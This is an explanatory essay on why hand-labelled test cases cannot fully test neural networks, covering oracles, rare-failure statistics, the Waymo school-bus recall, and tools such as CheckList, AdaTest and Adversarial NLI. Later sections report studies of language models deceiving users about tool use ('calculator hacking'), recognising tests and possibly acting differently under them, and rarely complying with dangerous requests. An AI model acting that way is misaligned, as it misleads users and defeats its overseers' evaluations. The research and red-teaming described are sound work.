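# The limits of hand-made test cases for deep neural networks with high-dimensional inputs

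## What a test case for a neural network is and why a person usually supplies the answer

A deep neural network is a program that computes its output by passing numbers through many layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron combines the values it receives, giving each a weight, then applies a fixed function to the result and passes it to the next layer. The whole network is a mathematical function that takes an image, a sound recording or a document as a long list of numbers and outputs a class name, a steering angle or a piece of text. Engineers choose the number of layers and how they connect, but a training algorithm sets the weights. It adjusts them step by step until the network's outputs on a large collection of examples come close to the answers attached to those examples. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) point out in *DeepXplore*, an early paper on testing such networks automatically,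 that even the developers mostly do not know what rules a network has learned. They therefore have to run the network to find its errors.

Testing a program means running it on chosen inputs and checking the outputs. A test case is an input together with the output that a correct system should give for it. For a network that tells cats from dogs, a test case is a photograph plus the word "cat" or "dog". Software testers call that word the expected output, and machine-learning researchers call it the label. The survey *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) uses "test case" more loosely, so that a toy training set can also count as one when the learning program itself is under test. For a trained network, the narrower definition is enough.

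People make most of these test cases by hand, or at least supply the answers. How much they can learn about a network from such test cases depends on which inputs they choose and how accurately and easily they can determine the right answers.

### Who decides that an output is right

A sorting routine is a program that puts a list of numbers in order. Because "sorted" can be defined in one sentence, a second program of a few lines can check the routine's output. It confirms that no number is smaller than the one before it and that the output contains exactly the numbers that went in. This check works for any list, including lists no person has ever looked at, so a tester can generate a million random lists overnight and know by morning whether the routine sorted each one correctly.

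Programmers have no definition of "cat" that they could apply to a grid of pixels. In the doctoral thesis *Manifold-based Testing of Machine Learning Systems*, Byun (2022) gives an imaginary specification that a classifier, shown a clear picture of a cat or a dog, shall assign the correct label with 95% accuracy. The specification sets how often the network must be right but doesn't define what counts as a cat, so someone must already know which label is correct for each photograph. Byun concludes that logic cannot capture the relation between input and output in such tasks, and that correctness has to be specified one example at a time, through input-output pairs that people have labelled by hand.

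An oracle is whatever decides whether an output is right, such as a person, a specification, another program or a rule. In their 2015 survey, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to work by William Howden in 1978 and define an oracle as a function that accepts or rejects a system's observed behaviour, though it may give no verdict in some cases. They compare it with the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer and that nobody can know except in trivial cases. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. An unsound oracle produces what *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls a miss, where the tester believes that a faulty program has passed. An incomplete one produces a false alarm. A person who labels a test case by hand is an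 oracle that can make both mistakes, so the label may differ from the ground truth.

The oracle problem is the difficulty of determining, with reasonable effort, whether an output is correct. An early and much-cited account is Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), which covers programs that have no oracle or whose correct output is too difficult to work out in practice. Barr and colleagues describe the problem as telling desired from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. They regard it as the bottleneck of automated testing because decades of research had produced good ways of generating inputs, but none of these helped with checking the results. According to *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021), the problem persists in machine learning because many desired properties are hard to specify formally and often require domain knowledge.

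Conventional software offers several ways around this problem. Of the 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 that Barr and colleagues collected, 317 rely on a formal specification and 245 derive an oracle from another source, such as an earlier version of the program. Another 76 use implicit oracles, which detect signs of trouble, mainly crashes, without knowledge of the task. An image classifier has no full specification, and it does not crash when it labels a cat as a dog, because the wrong label is still a well-formed output. Derived oracles can give partial help. When no such oracle is available, the tester relies on a person, a situation that only 56 of the 694 publications address. Barr and colleagues distinguish the effort of writing down what is correct from the effort of evaluating what the program did. They add that people take longer to judge arbitrary inputs than recognisable ones.

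For classifiers, the human effort goes mostly into writing down the answer. A person labels each input once, and a simple program can then compare the labels with the outputs of any number of networks, including retrained versions of the same one. Sometimes the label is a by-product of other work. The driving data that Pei and colleagues used pair each frame from a camera behind the windscreen with the steering angle that the human driver applied at that moment. Nobody had to annotate those frames, but the expected output is still a person's answer. A slightly different angle would often have done just as well, so the paper scores these networks by how far they deviate from the driver.

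Some evidence suggests that even in ordinary programming, the answer in a test case is harder to get right than the input. *Nexus* (2025) reports a preliminary study in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-nano, wrote tests for short programs from plain-English descriptions, and researchers examined the incorrect ones by hand. On HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, 89% of the incorrect test cases had a wrong expected output and 11% had an invalid input. Across all seven problem sets, invalid inputs never accounted for much more than a fifth of the errors. The study covered only one weak model and conventional code, so the proportions may not carry over to images or to people.

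### The input space, valid inputs and failures

An input is high-dimensional when it consists of many numbers that can vary separately. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 of them, each a whole number from 0 to 255, so there are 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸, possible images. MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits that researchers have used for decades, has this format and is very small by present standards. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers.

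A network's input space is the set of all inputs it can technically accept. Almost all of the 10¹⁸⁸⁸ images look like television static, and only a tiny part shows anything meaningful. As Byun notes, a network will process any data of the right structure, whatever the data mean, so a digit classifier that receives static still returns a digit. Testing every image is impossible, and testing images drawn at random would be useless because nobody could say what the right answer to static is.

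A test case therefore needs a valid input, meaning one to which a competent person can confidently assign an answer from the task's domain. The boundary between valid and invalid inputs is not sharp. Byun gives the example of a handwritten figure that looks like both a nine and a seven. Somebody might well write it, but it is not valid under this definition if a reader cannot decide between the two. A handwritten letter is also realistic, but it is not valid for a classifier that recognises only digits. Because the definition refers to a competent person, human judgement is needed both to decide whether the input makes sense and to decide what it shows. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) treats these as separate questions and uses both human assessors and automated checkers to assess artificially generated inputs.

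A failure is a wrong output for a valid input. Terms vary, and *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026), for example, uses "fault-inducing inputs" where others use "misbehaviours". If a digit classifier labels static as a three, that is not a failure, because no other answer would have been better.

In conventional software, a single failure is usually enough to show that the code contains a bug. This inference is weaker for a neural network because developers judge networks by statistical measures such as accuracy. *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* (2020) cautions that one or a few incorrect results do not necessarily indicate a bug. Under Byun's imaginary specification, a classifier could get five photographs in a hundred wrong and still conform. Knowing what failures have in common is therefore more informative. A failure type is a group of failures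 that share a cause or a recognisable condition. Pei and colleagues show a driving network that correctly steers left on one image of a road but steers right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version. If the darkness causes the error, a thousand darkened frames may yield a thousand failures of a single type. Pei and colleagues also note that anyone can multiply failing images with the same root cause by making tiny changes to one of them.

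### The held-out test set

Few teams write test cases for a network one by one. They usually collect a large dataset, have people label it, and hold part of it back from training. Byun describes a common split of 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. Developers use the training set to determine the weights and the validation set to choose between candidate networks. Part of the chosen network's validation score may come from a chance fit with those particular examples. Developers don't use the test set in either step. Each test case is a pair (x, y), where x is the input and y is the label. The test score of a network f is the share of cases in which f(x) = y, and it estimates how the network will do on further data of the same kind.

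This approach has merits because the test cases come from the world rather than a tester's imagination, most of them are valid, and the resulting score allows a fair comparison between networks. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. LeNet-5, one of the small networks in the DeepXplore experiments, reached an accuracy of 98.96%, or about 104 failures on the test images. The score alone doesn't show whether those failures are of two types or fifty.

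Byun objects that developers require only that the test set be separate from the training data. They don't check whether it is adequate, or whether the dataset resembles the world in which the network will operate. The aviation software standard DO-178C is stricter. It requires a certain level of completeness, which testers measure by recording which conditions and decisions in the source code their tests have exercised. This measure doesn't work for a neural network, which lacks explicit control logic.

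### Two complaints from 2017

Pei and colleagues have two objections to the prevailing practice. One is that labelling takes a prohibitive amount of human effort, and even experts have difficulty labelling a large dataset of complex inputs efficiently. Their example is a network that identifies malicious software. A security professional will have trouble telling whether a program file is malicious without running it. Running and monitoring it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no harm, takes so much computing time that labelling many files becomes hard.

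The example also qualifies Byun's remark that a network would be unnecessary if an automatic oracle existed. The remark is true of an oracle that is fast and easy to run. A sandbox can help to determine whether a file is malicious, but it is slow, so a network that gives a good guess at once may still be worth having. But malware is hard to label, while most adults can read a handwritten digit at a glance. Pei and colleagues give no figures for hours, wages or error rates in the section where they make the complaint.

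Their other reason is that test sets exercise only a small part of the rules a network has learned. Their first example is an ordinary program that fails on exactly one input, the hexadecimal number 0xdeadbeef. If the program accepts any 32-bit number, a random test has one chance in about 4.3 billion of hitting it. They then imagine a simplified network that sorts pictures into cars and faces, with one neuron that responds to noses and another that responds to the colour red. Suppose the network mistakes a face for a car whenever both neurons respond strongly. A picture of a clown would expose the error, but pictures of red noses are so rare that regular testing will very likely never include one.

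This argument makes two claims. The first, that rare combinations seldom turn up in a random sample, is a matter of arithmetic and needs no theory of neurons. The second, that neurons correspond to rules, so a tester can see from their activity which rules a test set has exercised, is far more contestable. According to a footnote in the paper itself, one cannot always map a neuron to a particular object or property. The supporting measurements are limited. They use neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons that a test set activates above a chosen threshold. The full MNIST test set reached between 57.7% and 83.6%, depending on the network, while a test set of PDF files for malware detection reached 100%. So even by the paper's own measure, not every test set falls short, and low coverage does not by itself show that the inactive neurons conceal errors.

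Both concerns are still current. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) lists the size of the problem domain and the oracle problem among the major limitations of traditional testing for machine learning, and *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* starts from a limited labelling budget.

They need separate evidence, however, because either can hold without the other. In the malware example, files are plentiful but verdicts are scarce. In the red-nose example, even a child can see that a clown has a face, but the dataset has no picture of one. Making labels easier to get would not add a clown to the dataset, and choosing better program files would not reduce the security professional's work on each file.

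## Collecting inputs: what a sample of ordinary cases misses

People who build a test set usually gather ordinary inputs from a camera, an archive or the web, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. The red-nose example suggests that such a sample will miss rare combinations. How many it misses depends on how rare they are and how many inputs the tester draws, and in simple cases the odds of missing one are easy to calculate.

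### How many tests a rare failure takes

If a network fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet in use, a test on one input drawn at random from the same source misses the failure with probability 1 − p. If a tester draws n such inputs independently, all n tests miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, derive the same formula for systems such as aircraft controls and point out that it assumes a constant p. The formula also assumes that the tester recognises the failure, which requires a correct label for that input.

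If a kind of failure occurs with probability p = 1/10,000 on each input, a sample of n = 10,000 inputs, the size of the MNIST test set, will contain one such failure on average. The chance of seeing none is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the tester has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 tests, the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for n.

A network may well have several such weaknesses. The table assumes twenty independent failure types, each with a frequency of one in 10,000.

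| Random tests | Chance of seeing a given type | Types seen out of twenty, on average | Chance of seeing all twenty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1.9 | practically zero |
| 10,000 | 63% | 12.6 | 0.01% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 19.0 | 36% |
| 60,000 | 99.8% | 19.95 | 95% |

These weaknesses barely lower accuracy. Together the twenty types cause errors on only one input in 500, so a classifier with no other faults would score 99.8%. Of the twelve or thirteen types that 10,000 tests reveal, about seven will appear exactly once. Testers can rarely identify the underlying condition from a single failing image, although statisticians can use the number of types seen only once to estimate how many remain unseen. Tripling the number of tests also triples the labelling work.

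Real samples often provide less evidence than the formula assumes because their inputs resemble one another. For example, 10,000 frames from one afternoon's drive show much the same road and weather, so they provide far less evidence than 10,000 independent draws would.

### What a clean test run establishes

When n tests show no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate p at the usual 95% confidence level is the value at which such a result would have only a 5% chance. That value satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and −ln 0.05 is 2.996, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Testing 10,000 images without a failure therefore supports the claim that the network fails on at most three inputs in 10,000. A service that processes a million images a day could still have up to 300 failures daily.

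*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

That figure is a lower bound because it assumes a perfect record. If the fleet had the human death rate and engineers wanted to estimate it to within 20%, they would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. The calculation treats every mile as an independent trial with the same risk, whatever the road or weather. More common events take fewer miles to measure. Americans reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without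 an injury would be enough to show that the fleet matches that benchmark.

Safety engineers had reached similar conclusions about conventional software two decades earlier. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If failures arrive at a constant average rate, as they assumed, such a program fails on average once in about 10 billion hours. The expected wait for a single failure is more than a million years when testing one copy, and still 114 years when testing 10,000 copies in parallel. Even then, one failure would be too little evidence for a reliable estimate of the failure rate.

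The one exception in their calculation is a system that receives few inputs in service and can be tested quickly, because engineers can then test it much faster than it operates. For a system with one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, the expected test time for the same ten-hour target falls to 1.32 years. A computer can likewise run an image classifier on stored photographs far faster than a camera collects them. But Butler and Finelli add that the tester must also determine whether each answer is correct, which often takes much longer than running the program. If that check depends on a human label, the speed of labelling limits the speed of testing.

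Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failure has probability t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for another t hours without failure. A thousand failure-free hours therefore give an even chance of a thousand more. An even chance of a billion hours, the order of magnitude that civil aviation demands, would require a billion failure-free hours of testing. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours but wants an even chance of a million must essentially believe before testing that the program will run that long. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use.

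The same paper contains failure data from a command-and-control system whose developers repaired each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total test time grew nearly twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The frequent faults had appeared early, and the rare ones remained. Littlewood and Strigini also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. These were conventional programs, so the proportions may differ for neural networks.

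These limits are a problem only for systems that must almost never fail. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. A tester who needs to show only that a network fails on fewer than one input in a thousand can do so with 3,000 tests, if the network passes them all, and a small team can label that many images.

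### Forecasting failures from near misses

A pass gives the tester little information, because a network that almost failed gets the same mark as one that was not close to failing. Language models allow a finer measurement, since the same query can produce different answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces a particular unwanted behaviour. A model that complies with a dangerous request once in a thousand attempts may still refuse it a hundred times in a row. Researchers can estimate the elicitation probability by sampling many answers to the same query or, for one specific answer, calculate it directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word.

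They then convert each elicitation probability q into a score, −log(−log q), and rank the queries. They fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries scoring at least that high. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the most dangerous query in a much larger set. With 1,000 queries, for example, they use the growth in scores from the top 1% to the top 0.1% to predict the score at the top 0.001%, which would appear among 100,000. The method is justified by extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest members of a sample. The theory allows three general shapes for the upper end of a distribution, and the method assumes the Gumbel shape, for which the relationship is approximately linear.

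To check the forecasts, the researchers had one AI model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. But the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten.

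Jones and colleagues also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single query is very dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing the behaviour, the formula for repeated tests gives an 86% chance that at least one of them will.

The method depends on just ten queries, so its forecasts are sensitive to which ones happen to be drawn, and the experiments never extrapolated by more than a factor of about a thousand. They also assumed that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, whereas real attackers adapt to the model. Outputs were easy to judge because a program could search them for a particular sentence or keyword. Most importantly, the tester has to define the behaviour before measuring it, so the method cannot reveal a type of failure that nobody has thought of.

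### Pixels and conditions

None of these formulas contains the number of pixels. A failure with a frequency of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests to find with 95% probability, whether the image has 784 pixels or millions. This supports a reasonable objection to arguments from high dimension: natural images fill only a tiny part of the input space, so we can't infer how many tests a digit classifier needs from the 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible digit images. Doubling the width and height of a photograph quadruples the number of pixels but adds no new situations. Conversely, the 0xdeadbeef fault is hard to find even though the program's input is a single number.

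A sample of ordinary cases can miss rare combinations of conditions, and high-dimensional inputs can show many conditions at once. If a street scene varies in eight factors, such as weather, time of day and road type, and each factor has five possible values, there are 5⁸, or 390,625, different scenes. If fog and horses each appear independently in 1% of images, a horse in fog appears in about one image in 10,000. With a third independent condition of the same rarity, the combination appears in about one in a million.

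Pairwise coverage reduces the number of scenes. The tester chooses scenes so that every value of each factor appears at least once with every value of every other factor. Eight factors with five values each form 28 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of values, so the scenes must cover 700 combinations. One scene covers 28 of them, one per pair, so the tester needs at least 25 scenes.

A standard construction needs 49 scenes:

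1. Label each scene with two numbers, a and b, both from 0 to 6. This gives 49 scenes.
2. Number seven of the factors i = 0 to 6, and give factor i the remainder of a + i·b after division by 7. Give the eighth factor the value b.
3. Because 7 is a prime number, any two factors now show every pair of values from 0 to 6 in exactly one scene.
4. The factors have only five values, 0 to 4, so replace every 5 and 6 with any permitted value. All the required pairs are still there.

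The 49 scenes are about one in 8,000 of the full set. They can contain at most 2,744 of the 7,000 combinations of three values, so at least 60% of those combinations never occur. If a network fails only when fog, a horse and a wet road coincide, a pairwise set may well miss it.

Each pair also appears in only about two scenes on average. That may be enough to test a conventional program in which a faulty instruction runs whenever two settings meet, but a network may recognise one horse in fog and miss the next, so a single pass is weak evidence that it handles the combination. The share of failures in the set does not estimate the real failure rate, because rare combinations are far more common in the set than in use. Someone also has to choose the factors, so pairwise coverage would lead a tester to the red nose only if the list already included noses and colours.

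### Driverless taxis and stopped school buses

Waymo's driverless taxis had a failure that depended on an unusual combination of circumstances. Taxis that had stopped, or were stopping, for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm sometimes drove on while those signals were still active. Waymo reported the failure to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road-safety regulator, which published the filing as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The recall covered 3,067 vehicles.

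The software has features that keep the taxi out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. Waymo says these features were present earlier without causing the behaviour. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. With that change, the system sometimes classified the waiting taxi as an obstruction to the bus, and the taxi moved off to clear the way.

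Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, and the first known case occurred on 22 September. Engineers identified the behaviour in October while analysing a rise in such events, and the company updated all affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The filing does not describe the tests that Waymo ran before the release, so it is not evidence that those tests lacked school buses.

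The mileage calculation also assumes that the software stays the same while the miles accumulate. At the pace that Kalra and Paddock assumed, 3,067 cars would cover 275 million miles in about five months. But the August release was current for only eleven weeks, and driving on earlier releases could not have revealed a behaviour that first appeared with this one. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can also introduce a new fault, and the only way they see to gain high confidence that it has not is to run the repaired program for a long time.

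A system can have a good average record and still fail in this way. Waymo's chief safety officer, quoted in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), claimed that the company's cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. Even if that figure is right, it is an average over all driving, so it doesn't show how the cars behave beside a stopped school bus.

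The update did not end the incidents. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 of them, and Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes the district's complaint that five happened after Waymo's letter of 5 November, which offered reassurance about software updates. Some of the cars involved in those five may not have had the new software yet, since the rollout took until 17 November.

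A later incident had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car prompted a remote human assistant to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles during the same stop. From the pavement, this would look like the failure in the recall, but it began with a person's wrong answer, so testing the corrected software alone might not reveal it.

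### Test inputs from production traffic

Companies whose products have many users can also take test inputs from actual use. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) write in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that hand-written, synthetic or adversarial prompts can be narrow, unrepresentative or recognisable as tests. Both work at OpenAI and contributed to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which tests an alternative to such prompts.

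The researchers randomly sample past ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying information, and cut each one off after a user's message. An unreleased model then writes the next reply, and another model grades it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. Nobody has to write prompts or judge replies by hand, but the results depend on the grader's accuracy. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

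The researchers compared the random sample with production prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. In the 13 cases where the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the random sample correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 and the selected prompts in 7. Both sets came from real traffic, so this result favours random over selected prompts but is not direct evidence about hand-written ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that many of the company's traditional evaluations also draw on production traffic.

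The frequency estimates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no better overall than assuming that each misbehaviour would remain as common as in the previous model. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had performed a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

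Real conversations did have a clear advantage in realism over traditional evaluations. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to identify tests, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of those evaluations. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so a hand-made test set can give misleading results even if all its expected outputs are correct.

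Past traffic is still only a sample of past use. When the researchers replaced recent conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. A new model may also attract kinds of requests that old conversations don't contain, particularly if it comes with new tools.

Even a sample of this size can miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of one million. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. For rare but severe failures, the company still relies on targeted tests and red-teaming, in which testers look for inputs that make the model misbehave.

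## Inventing inputs: what people find when they write tests on purpose

A random sample may need tens of thousands of street photographs to include one horse in fog. A tester who thinks of that combination can go out and photograph it, but tests designed this way only cover conditions that somebody has thought of. As with a pairwise set, the share of failures among invented cases doesn't estimate the failure rate in use.

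### From one idea to many test cases

The tester starts with a capability the network should have or a condition it should cope with. She writes or photographs inputs that depend on it, states the correct answer for each, and counts the failures. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) turned this routine into CheckList, a method for testing language software. CheckList has a list of ten capabilities, such as handling negation, synonyms and the order of events, and a tool that expands one idea into many test cases.

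One of their examples concerns negation in sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text is positive, negative or neutral:

1. The tester writes a sentence, "I didn't love the food", and labels it negative.
2. She replaces three parts of it with slots, which gives the template "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}".
3. She lists words for each slot, for example "didn't" and "can't say I", then "love" and "like", then "food", "flight" and "service".
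4. The tool combines every entry with every other. These lists give 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, including "I can't say I like the service", and all of them are negative.

Ten entries per slot would give 1,000 test cases, and the tester would still state the expected output only once. In November 2019, Google's commercial sentiment service got 76.4% of the sentences from this template wrong.

The shared label is correct only if every entry preserves it. CheckList includes a language model that suggests words for a gap. For "I really ___ the flight", its suggestions include "enjoyed" and "liked" but also "regret", so a person has to sort them. If "regret" were left in a list of ten positive verbs, 100 of the 1,000 sentences would have a doubtful label, since somebody who didn't regret the flight may well have enjoyed it.

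Simple template sentences can reveal weaknesses that a held-out score misses. BERT, a 2018 language model, was trained to classify film reviews and gave the right answer for 91.5% of the held-out examples that contained a negation. Yet it failed on 84.8% of template sentences with the negation at the end, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". The template sentences are about air travel, so the change of subject may explain part of the gap. But three commercial services advertised for social media failed on 90.4% to 100% of the same sentences. These failure rates are dated, but they show how much a held-out score and a targeted test can differ for one network.

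### What a checklist adds to a tester's own ideas

Ribeiro and colleagues also measured how much the method helps. They asked 18 people with experience in language processing to test a version of BERT that detects duplicate questions on the website Quora. Everyone had two hours, including instructions. Six worked unaided, six received short descriptions of the capabilities, and six received the descriptions plus the templates and word suggestions. The table gives the averages per person.

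| Condition | Tests written | Cases per test | Capabilities tested | Bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 5.8 | 7.3 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| List of capabilities | 10.2 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| List and templates | 13.5 | 198 | 7.8 | 6.2 |

A "bug" here is a test whose failures the participant rated at least 3 on a five-point severity scale. Participants rated their own findings, but someone who had written none of the tests later gave almost the same ratings overall.

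Most of the gain came from the list, which raised the number of bugs found from 2.2 to 5.5. Adding templates multiplied the cases per test by 40 but raised the number of bugs by only 0.7, well within the variation between participants. These testers were limited more by a lack of ideas than by a lack of sentences. Templates may still matter for some bugs, because people without them sometimes tested the right concept with too little variety to expose the failure.

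The researchers then took CheckList to the Microsoft team responsible for one of the commercial services. The team already had its own benchmarks, including one for negation. In a session of about five hours, the team devised roughly 30 tests, implemented about 20 with the researchers' help, and found many bugs it had not known about. The session had no comparison group, so nobody knows what five hours of the team's usual testing would have found.

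### Photographs to order

A tester can't fill a slot in a photograph as easily as in a sentence. For ObjectNet, a test set published in 2019, Andrei Barbu and colleagues asked people to photograph household objects in their own homes and told them which background to use, how to turn the object and where to hold the camera. In ordinary photographs, bananas often lie on kitchen counters, so a network can use the counter to recognise the banana. ObjectNet breaks that link by varying the background independently of the object.

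A hand-made test set is expensive to extend and varies only the factors its designers chose. A network that does well on rotated objects and odd backgrounds may still fail on a stop sign half covered in snow.

### When a program proposes and a person chooses

In later tools, a program writes or searches for the tests and a person judges them. *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models* (Ribeiro and Lundberg, 2022) presents AdaTest, which works in a loop. The user opens a topic that contains a few tests. The tool puts about seven of them into a prompt, and the language model GPT-3 writes 25 to 150 similar ones. The tool runs these through the network under test and sorts them by how close they come to failing. The user reads only the top few, discards those that are invalid or have the wrong expected output, and adds the rest to the topic, where they shape the next round of suggestions.

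One user started with "This is not good", which the sentiment classifier scored 0 for positivity. A few rounds later, the user reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which it scored 0.94.

Ten people with a background in machine learning compared AdaTest with CheckList in eight-minute sessions. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest, and did worse with it only once, by a single test. Ribeiro and Lundberg also recruited 24 people with no technical background to look for harmless political comments that a content filter classified as toxic. These participants found ten times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with an interface in which they wrote every comment themselves. They always used AdaTest second, when they had already practised on the topic. The researchers estimate that practice accounts for at most a factor of 2.5, which would leave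 a factor of about four.

Both comparisons count failing inputs, with near-duplicates removed. A tool that directs its search towards known failures will find more of the same kind, so the figures don't measure how many more types of failure people found.

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to answering that. Its tool, AdaVision, finds existing photographs instead of writing sentences. It uses CLIP, a network that maps pictures and phrases to points in the same space, with each phrase near the pictures it describes. The user types a phrase such as "stop sign", the tool retrieves matching images from a collection of five billion, and the user marks some of them as passes, failures or off-topic. For the next search, the tool blends up to three marked images, preferably failures, into one point and searches between that point and the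 phrase. The results drift towards pictures that the network being tested gets wrong. GPT-3 suggests further phrases to try.

Each of 40 participants did one round with the full tool and one with a plain search of the same images, with 15 to 20 minutes for each. With the full tool, they found nearly twice as many failures, and twelve of them found at least two separate failure-prone topics, compared with one in the plain-search rounds. Participants discovered that Google's object detector missed stop signs and bicycles partly covered by snow, and that a strong image classifier, ViT-H/14, tended to predict "microwave" when an image showed a kitchen counter.

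Gao and colleagues retrained ViT-H/14 on 20 images from each of 30 topics to check whether such topics were real weaknesses or chance collections of difficult pictures. Its accuracy on fresh images from those topics rose from 72.6% to 91.2%, compared with 82.5% in a control run that used the same number of ordinary images of the same objects. Accuracy on the affected classes also rose from 78% to 84% across five other test sets, including ObjectNet.

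### Paying people to fool a model

Another way to get hard cases is to turn test writing into a contest. On Dynabench, a platform launched in 2020, people write inputs for a live model and immediately see whether it gets them wrong. Nie, Williams and colleagues had already used this approach for natural language inference in *Adversarial NLI* (2019). In this task, a model reads a passage and decides whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither.

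Online workers received a passage and one of the three labels. They had to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would label differently. They had up to five attempts in the first round and ten in later rounds. At least two other people checked each successful statement, and a third broke ties. One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby pitch while the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. This is definitely correct, but the model labeled it "neither".

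After each round the researchers trained a stronger model on the new examples and started again. In the first round, against BERT, 18.3% of the statements were verified failures, and each failure took an average of 199 seconds of work. Against RoBERTa, an improved successor, the share fell to 8.1% and the time rose to 355 seconds. The third round added news, fiction and other sources to the Wikipedia passages, and on the Wikipedia passages alone the share fell again, to 6.9%. Untrained people could still make the best models of 2019 fail within minutes, but these times don't show how long it would take with a current model.

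The test sets contain only statements that the model current at the time got wrong, a form of selection known as adversarial filtering. The statements are not sorted by the kinds of reasoning the writers exploited, so Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, had to label these by hand for all 3,200 examples in the three development sets.

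### Why invented tests cluster

People start from what is familiar. The unaided group in the CheckList study tested only four of the ten capabilities and did not test the order of events. In *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs*, Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) watched six practitioners test language models for half an hour each. One began with simple sums because a children's maths textbook was lying nearby. Another asked about restaurants in Seattle, the sort of question they usually put to a search engine.

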